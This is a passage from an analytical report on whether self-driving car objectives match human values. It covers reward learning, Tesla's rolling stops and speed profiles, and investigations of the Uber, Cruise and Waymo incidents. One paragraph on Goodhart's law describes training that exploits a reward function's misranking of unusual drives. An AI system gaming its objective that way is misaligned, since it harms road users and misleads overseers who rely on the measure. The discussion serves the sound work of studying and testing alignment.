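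Putting a dollar price on a death at least makes public how a car weighs deaths against other costs. But Goodall's example of the helmeted motorcyclist shows what can go wrong when a car minimises costs in dollars. The price also doesn't determine who should bear a risk, because the total cost is the same whether the passenger or a cyclist faces that risk.

### Learning the objective from people

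Instead of writing a reward function, developers can use imitation learning, which trains a network to do what human drivers did in the same situation. The network learns courtesies that nobody thinks to specify, such as easing off near a child or leaving a gap for someone to merge. As Goodall warned, it also copies what people do wrong, such as speeding and tailgating. Developers can select recordings from careful drivers, but they have to decide who counts as careful.

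Imitation is often only the start of training. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that first learns from expert drivers and from scores based on rules, which themselves contain value judgments. Its developers then refine it using both the scores and examples of desirable and undesirable paths, because training on preferences alone tends to be unstable.

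A second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that would best explain a person's driving. If a driver regularly gives up three seconds to leave a cyclist another metre, the software infers that she values the extra metre at least as much as the three seconds. It can then apply the same trade-off on roads she has never driven. But it may treat her mistakes as preferences, for example by inferring that she doesn't care about a cyclist when she drifts towards him while looking at her phone.

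Traditional versions of this technique can weigh only the features a developer listed in advance, so a cyclist's fear counts only if it is on the list. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can check the inferred reward function without already knowing the right one.

*QuickLAP* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of checking whether an objective matches what a person wants. It describes a system that uses a person's physical corrections and remarks to infer how much weight they give to avoiding different obstacles. In a driving simulator, the system estimated these weights more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The estimates could be checked because the person was also simulated, with known weights that put traffic cones and other cars well above puddles, but a real passenger has no list of weights to check against.

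The third approach is to ask people which of two drives they prefer. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes having people choose the more ethically appropriate drive in each pair. A network gives each moment of a drive a reward. It uses the difference between two drives' total rewards to predict which one people will prefer, much as the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues does for crash outcomes. Training adjusts the rewards to fit people's answers. This can capture values that people hold but don't always act on, since someone who speeds may still prefer to watch a car that doesn't.

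However, people's answers depend on what they can see and whom they identify with. A viewer in the passenger's position may not notice that a close pass frightened a cyclist. Two cars can also look identical on video even if one would crash once in 10,000 such drives and the other once in a million. Preference training therefore needs another source for the penalty on rare crashes, the part that the published reward functions got most badly wrong.

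*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) explores using brain signals as a more natural source of rewards than asking people to rank what they see. These signals might capture unease that people can't describe, but a passenger's calm is not evidence that a cyclist outside the car is safe.

If a driving system is built on a language model, developers can also give it rules in ordinary words, such as "leave cyclists plenty of room". These rules express values as people state them, and anyone can read them. They also bring back the problem of open texture, because "plenty" has no exact meaning. GPT-3.5's answers to crash dilemmas differed between two studies that described the scenes and the task differently, so developers would have to test whether rewording a rule changed the driving.

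### Rolling stops at Tesla

Companies can also give cars human driving habits deliberately. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW stresses that Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, so a car using it is not strictly self-driving. But the software sets the car's speed and determines whether it stops.

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its driving software that could roll through some all-way stops, which are junctions where the law requires traffic from every direction to stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the conditions. The driver had to switch the feature on in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software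 had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

Someone had decided when the car should break the law and written the decision down in detail, so this was not an error of perception or an accident of training. According to InsideEVs, drivers could later choose among three profiles, and two of them, Average and Assertive, allowed rolling stops.

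Tesla's rolling-stop feature mainly benefited the people in the car, and perhaps the drivers behind. With gentle braking, rolling through at 5.6 mph saves a little over a second, plus the time the car would have spent stopped. Anyone the cameras missed would bear most of the added risk. Tesla's conditions were sensible as long as detection worked, but a full stop gives a driver or a computer more time to detect anyone missed earlier. The manoeuvre would violate the principles of D'Amato and colleagues.

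Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature through a software update. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths caused by the feature. That is some evidence in the feature's favour, but the report doesn't include how many drivers had turned it on or how often their cars used it. A year later, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars for faults that included incomplete stops and speeding (Fortune, 2023).

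### Speed profiles

Tesla's later software offers speed as a choice of character. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, describes five profiles:

- **Sloth:** drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill:** keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
- **Standard:** drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry:** drives faster and changes lane more often.
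- **Mad Max:** drives faster still, with more frequent lane changes.

Sloth, the default in this manual, is the only profile whose definition mentions the speed limit. But in every profile, the software uses posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas. Other drivers' habits can therefore influence a car's speed even if its owner would prefer to obey the limit.

According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, and the scroll wheel now changes the profile instead of setting an exact margin over the speed limit. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI had called a maximum speed set by the driver an "anti pattern" and said the company was training the software to fit drivers' personal preferences. But the profiles don't reliably suit even the drivers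 who choose them. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit, or that the profiles changed between updates.

*Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that when the American regulator asked Tesla about the mode in 2025, the regulator said the human driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible, and *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the regulator is now reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones.

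In Europe, the dispute is partly about whether matching traffic is an acceptable aim. Tesla says cars using its supervised self-driving system match the speed of surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Sweden's transport administration wants the EU to reject the system unless Tesla disables the feature that lets the car exceed posted limits (newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026)). Matching traffic suits passengers and the drivers behind them, but a 30 km/h limit exists largely for pedestrians. If many cars did this, they would also match one another, and a speed that no legislature had chosen could become normal.

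Speeding alone doesn't prove that the training objective is wrong. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a study by a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, found that a Tesla exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in Brussels and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the testers used the standard mode and had turned off the setting that raises the maximum speed. The car often recognised the 30 km/h sign, then indicated a few seconds later that the limit was 50.

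In Badea and Artus's terms, this looks like an instrumental mistake about which limit applied, whereas the rolling stop was a mistake of intention. To tell the two kinds of mistake apart, a regulator would need to see which limit the software was using. The car was also cautious around pedestrians and often gave way to them.

### Measuring the match

Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of everyone it affects. Their checks can expose a bad reward function but can't show that one is good. In a fuller test, people could say which they preferred in each of many pairs of drives not used in training, and researchers could count how often the reward function ranked the drives the same way.

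Researchers should measure an objective's agreement with people's preferences separately for passengers, other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and residents. An objective might agree with passengers 90% of the time and with cyclists 55%, barely better than chance, and an average across groups would hide the difference. Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard because people within a group disagree. If 80% of cyclists prefer the wider pass in every pair they compare, even the best objective can match only 80% of their answers.

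Crash risk needs a separate test because video doesn't show it. Researchers could calculate the crash rate that the reward function allows and compare it with a public limit. Asking people what risk they would accept may not produce a usable figure. Roff cites the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles are inconsistent in a way that no fixed set of scores can reproduce. A limit set by law, with its consequences published, would be a steadier standard.

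Researchers should test the trained car as well as its training objective. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A reward function may rank ordinary drives correctly but strange ones wrongly, and training tends to produce the strange ones if they score well. Researchers should therefore show people drives by the trained car, including its behaviour in rare and dangerous simulated scenes, and repeat the test after every major update.

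Data from real roads are harder to interpret when drivers decide where to use the system. In *Article 39*, which presents its studies for European approval, Tesla concedes that people may use the system in different conditions from those in which they drive themselves. A robotaxi company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning one of two objectives to each trip, after both had passed the safety tests. It could then compare journey times, speeds past schools and the room left for cyclists, and ask both passengers and people on the route what they thought.

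Such a trial could still find that passengers prefer 44 km/h on a street where residents want 30 km/h. No single training objective would match both preferences, but a company that trained its cars to please passengers could no longer claim that its cars drove the way people wanted.

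## What failures on public roads show

Until a company runs such a trial, the best evidence about self-driving cars in traffic comes from investigations of failures and from crash statistics. Investigators can often establish whether a car acted on wrong information, pursued the wrong aim, or applied a sensible rule to a case it did not fit. Crash statistics show how many people were hurt but seldom why.

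### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber had modified the car, a Volvo, to drive itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg in the last seconds before the crash.

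| Seconds before impact | What the car took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
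| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. The car therefore tracked her for more than five seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road. Badea and Artus would call this an instrumental mistake, although the system reported no sensor failure.

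Fortune (2019) quoted investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's final report states more precisely that the software gave pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's assumption about where people cross was bad, but fixing it alone would probably not have saved her.

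When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in emergencies, during which the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. If hard braking after the pause could no longer prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard just to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

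The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of each fault's contribution. The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that point would have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop, but immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. However, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

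These limits were value judgments. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres, so somebody had to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for fewer needless stops. Uber relied on the operator to handle the remaining danger, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

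After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when a crash was certain. Keeping the history gives the car more accurate information about its surroundings. Braking to make a crash less severe changes the car's objective, which better sensors would not have done.

### The pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car had detected a person, but it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

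The car misidentified the kind of crash it had been in and moved off as though nobody was underneath. It was following a rule to leave the traffic lane after a collision. That rule has a good purpose, since a car that stays in the lane can cause another crash. Most drivers would pull over after scraping a door, but a driver who had just run over somebody would stay still until he knew where the person was.

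Better detection would have prevented the dragging, but the car would still have had a rule that let it move without evidence that the space beneath it was clear. A stricter rule would require the car to stay still after hitting a person until a sensor or a human confirmed that moving was safe, which would have protected the woman even if the car could not detect her.

At the earlier prices of $20 for an hour's delay and $11.6 million for a death, delaying 100 people by ten minutes each costs about $330. If staying put would cause that delay, pulling over is worth it only if the chance of killing someone is below about one in 35,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her cannot be nearly that confident that pulling over is safe.

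Regulators also depended at first on what Cruise told them. Fortune reports that in early communications with some of them, the company said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not disclose that it had dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed the company's conduct. According to Cruise, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event for officials without pointing out the dragging, but found no proof that they had intended to mislead anyone. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies.

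The first half of the video shows what looks like a crash that a human driver caused and a robotaxi could hardly have avoided. A regulator who saw only that half could have recorded the crash correctly in the statistics and still missed the failure.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. This is one of the traffic rules least open to interpretation.

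Waymo's cars nevertheless kept passing school buses in Austin. The city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter that federal regulators later published. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations to between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place.

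Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo identified a software problem that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, although Education Week (2026) gives 23. Talk1370 reported another on 25 March.

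The description of the original defect fits either a misreading of the rule or an error of fact. A car that treated a bus's stop arm like an ordinary stop sign would stop, check for traffic and drive on, but so would a car that lost sight of the flashing lights after stopping.

The cause is clearer for the violation on 12 January, which the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. An empty Waymo car coming towards the bus was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied.

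A person made the factual error here, in conditions that should be the best for a handover, since the car had stopped safely and could have waited for as long as the children needed. Adding a human did not help, because one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving again. Waymo could require a second check before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus folds its stop arms. Either would delay the passenger by about a minute when the bus turned out to be an ordinary one.

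### Whether Waymo should have stood down

The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off students. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of the regulator NHTSA whether it had done so or planned to. A spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused the district's request (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). In the same article, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week, that none of the violations had involved a collision, and that its cars performed better around buses than human drivers.

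People break this law far more often in total. The safety officer put human violations in Austin at more than 10,000 a year before the district reduced them, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers still commit the vast majority. The totals don't show whether Waymo's cars did better, because people also drive past far more buses.

At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.5% of the total if people commit 10,000. Its cars did better than people only if they accounted for more than that share of the city's encounters with stopped school buses. If the district has cut human violations to 5,000, the threshold rises to about 1%. Checking the company's claim requires knowing its actual share of encounters.

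Human drivers seem to learn from a ticket. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo received more than 20. The comparison is partly unfair, since a fleet meets many more buses than one commuter. But all of Waymo's cars run the same software, so the district could reasonably expect one warning to correct all of them.

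Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once it has proof that its software is breaking road rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Whether to keep operating is a question about values, whatever caused the violations. Waymo's passengers got rides during the school run, while children bore an added risk that neither they nor the district had agreed to.

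A pause of a few hours a day until Waymo had tested its repair would have been a small disruption compared with the possible harm to a child. Waymo could answer that some of its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who may pass school buses more often. That would be a good answer if the figures supported it, but the disruption would still have been small compared with the possible harm.

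On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's list has 19 violations before the update and only a handful after it, so NHTSA must be counting incidents not on that list, perhaps from other cities.

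Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period covers about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have issued some 30 citations at its autumn 2025 rate. If bus cameras and ticketing worked as before, the later software is much better. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's count can both be true, since the incidents NHTSA counted could have happened mostly between November and March or led to no citation.

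The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its final findings are likely in early 2027. It has no power to enforce them, although companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

### When stopping does harm

Lung and Carlson report that a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* adds that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its figures deserve less weight than a fire department's log would.

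Human drivers usually treat a junction with dead lights as an all-way stop and take turns. A robotaxi that is unsure whether to cross can reasonably wait, and one waiting car does little harm. In a blackout, however, every robotaxi in the area becomes unsure at the same time, and if they all wait, they can block a street.

The cars may have correctly detected that the lights were off, so the failure looks less like a factual error than a sensible rule applied in a situation its designers had not prepared for. It also shows a gap in how planners measure harm. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, adds up the risk to everyone near the car. It leaves out a patient waiting for an ambulance two miles away, even though a stationary car can delay the ambulance by 40 minutes.

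Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should have. HeadTopics reports that in April 2026 an empty one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio after its system had identified that the water might be too deep. It slowed down but didn't stop. Of the failures on record, this is among the closest to a pure mistake of intention, because the car continued after its system had detected the danger.

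A crash in Santa Monica, California, is harder to classify. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school, leaving her with minor injuries. According to HeadTopics, she had climbed out of a car in a line of stopped traffic, and the robotaxi was traveling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi was cautious enough.

Assuming the same response time and braking as in the earlier cyclist example, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 17 mph and under 3 metres from 10 mph. The speed limit is therefore not enough to judge whether the car drove well. A careful and competent driver, the standard in British law, might have slowed further on seeing children getting out of cars, but no law specifies by how much.

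### What the crash figures measure

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers, which implies a human rate of about 3.7 per million miles. Chance alone might move Waymo's count of about 180 crashes by 15% either way, too little to explain the gap. According to HeadTopics, the company puts the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95%.

Fatal accidents are too rare for an equally firm comparison. Mobileye's researchers assumed that human drivers have one per 30 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about nine fatal accidents over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with half that rate would have had four or five, and a difference that small can easily be due to chance.

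The 82% figure depends more on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate than on luck. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, but police and insurers miss some human crashes, and robotaxis may drive a different mix of streets and hours than ordinary drivers do. Outsiders can check part of the comparison because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, as Waymo did after the one in Santa Monica. The distance driven and the human benchmark still come from Waymo. Insurance claims would be a useful check because the injured party files them.

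Average drivers are also a lower standard than careful ones. If careful drivers had half as many injury-causing crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo's advantage over them would be 64% instead of 82%, which is still a large improvement. But that result would apply only to Waymo, not to another company's software or to Tesla's driving profiles, which a person has to supervise.

As Hölzer warned, a total can also hide who gets hurt. The table compares two invented fleets with human drivers over the same distance.

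| People injured | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 70 | 4 | 9 |
| On foot or on a bicycle | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 18 |

Compared with human drivers, both fleets reduce total injuries by 82% and make everyone safer. But Fleet A reduces injuries to people in vehicles by 94% and injuries to pedestrians and cyclists by only 53%. A cyclist could welcome Fleet A and still object to it, because the company could have built Fleet B instead with no increase in total injuries.

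Crash rates leave out some failures. According to Waymo, none of the school bus violations under investigation involved a collision, so they did not affect its crash rate. Neither did the delay to the ambulance or fire engine that spent 40 minutes behind stalled cars. A low crash rate is strong evidence that a company's cars keep people from injury, which is the value most people would put first, but it is little evidence of whether the cars respect other values.

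A handful of failures does not show that the cars are badly aligned either. A single event can prove that a defect exists, but to find out how common it is, researchers need to know how many times the cars met the same situation and handled it well. News reports cover a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, but not each of the thousands of Austin drivers who do the same. The Tempe crash also involved an unfinished test system from 2018, and Uber later addressed its faults.

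### Which views the record favours

These events fit best with the view that some misalignment will remain and people must manage it. In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, designers had not provided for what happened, and outsiders did much to expose it. Waymo's first repair in Austin was not enough. But the events are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because almost any failure is consistent with a theory that predicts failures. They support the view's practical advice more than the view itself, especially the advice to decide in advance when a fleet must stop.

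The failures also fit well with the view that traffic law supplies the values. The law or ordinary care already required a car to brake for a woman crossing the road, stay still with someone underneath it, and wait for a school bus, so these cases called for no new moral theory. There was less guidance on how fast to drive past a line of stopped cars outside a school.

Exact rules are only a partial remedy. The school bus law was already clear, and the cars broke it because the software or a remote assistant misjudged the situation. Precise requirements could still have helped in other cases. For example, a rule that a car must not move after a collision with a pedestrian until someone has located the pedestrian is easy to state and test.

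Cruise's pullover and the stalled cars in the blackout support Badea and Artus's argument, because in both incidents a reasonable rule defeated its own purpose. But neither incident shows that better rules must also fail.

Public judgments about whom to sacrifice were not relevant, because the car did not face a choice between victims in any of these cases. The cases also can't show whether self-driving cars distribute risk fairly. The people the cars hit in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica were all on foot, but three cases that drew investigations are not a representative sample.

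To settle more, companies would have to publish figures for situations as well as for crashes:

- how many stopped school buses their cars met, and how many they passed illegally, whether or not anyone issued a ticket
- how often their cars delayed emergency vehicles, and for how long
- how many questions their cars sent to remote assistants, and how many answers were wrong
- how much room their cars left for cyclists and how fast they drove past schools
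- how each of these figures changed when the software did

Testing fairness also requires comparing planners, because injury counts cannot show what a different planner would have done on the same roads. A company could replay its recorded drives in a simulator, using a planner that gives more weight to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians, and publish how the risk to each group changed. If total risk stayed the same while cyclists became much safer, the company's current software would resemble Fleet A's.

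After a serious crash, investigators need the kind of record that Uber gave the NTSB, which listed each classification, predicted path and braking decision in order. They should also have the car's estimates of probability and harm as separate numbers. Companies can release these figures without revealing their code. An independent auditor should check them against the original recordings, since Cruise's first accounts to some regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.
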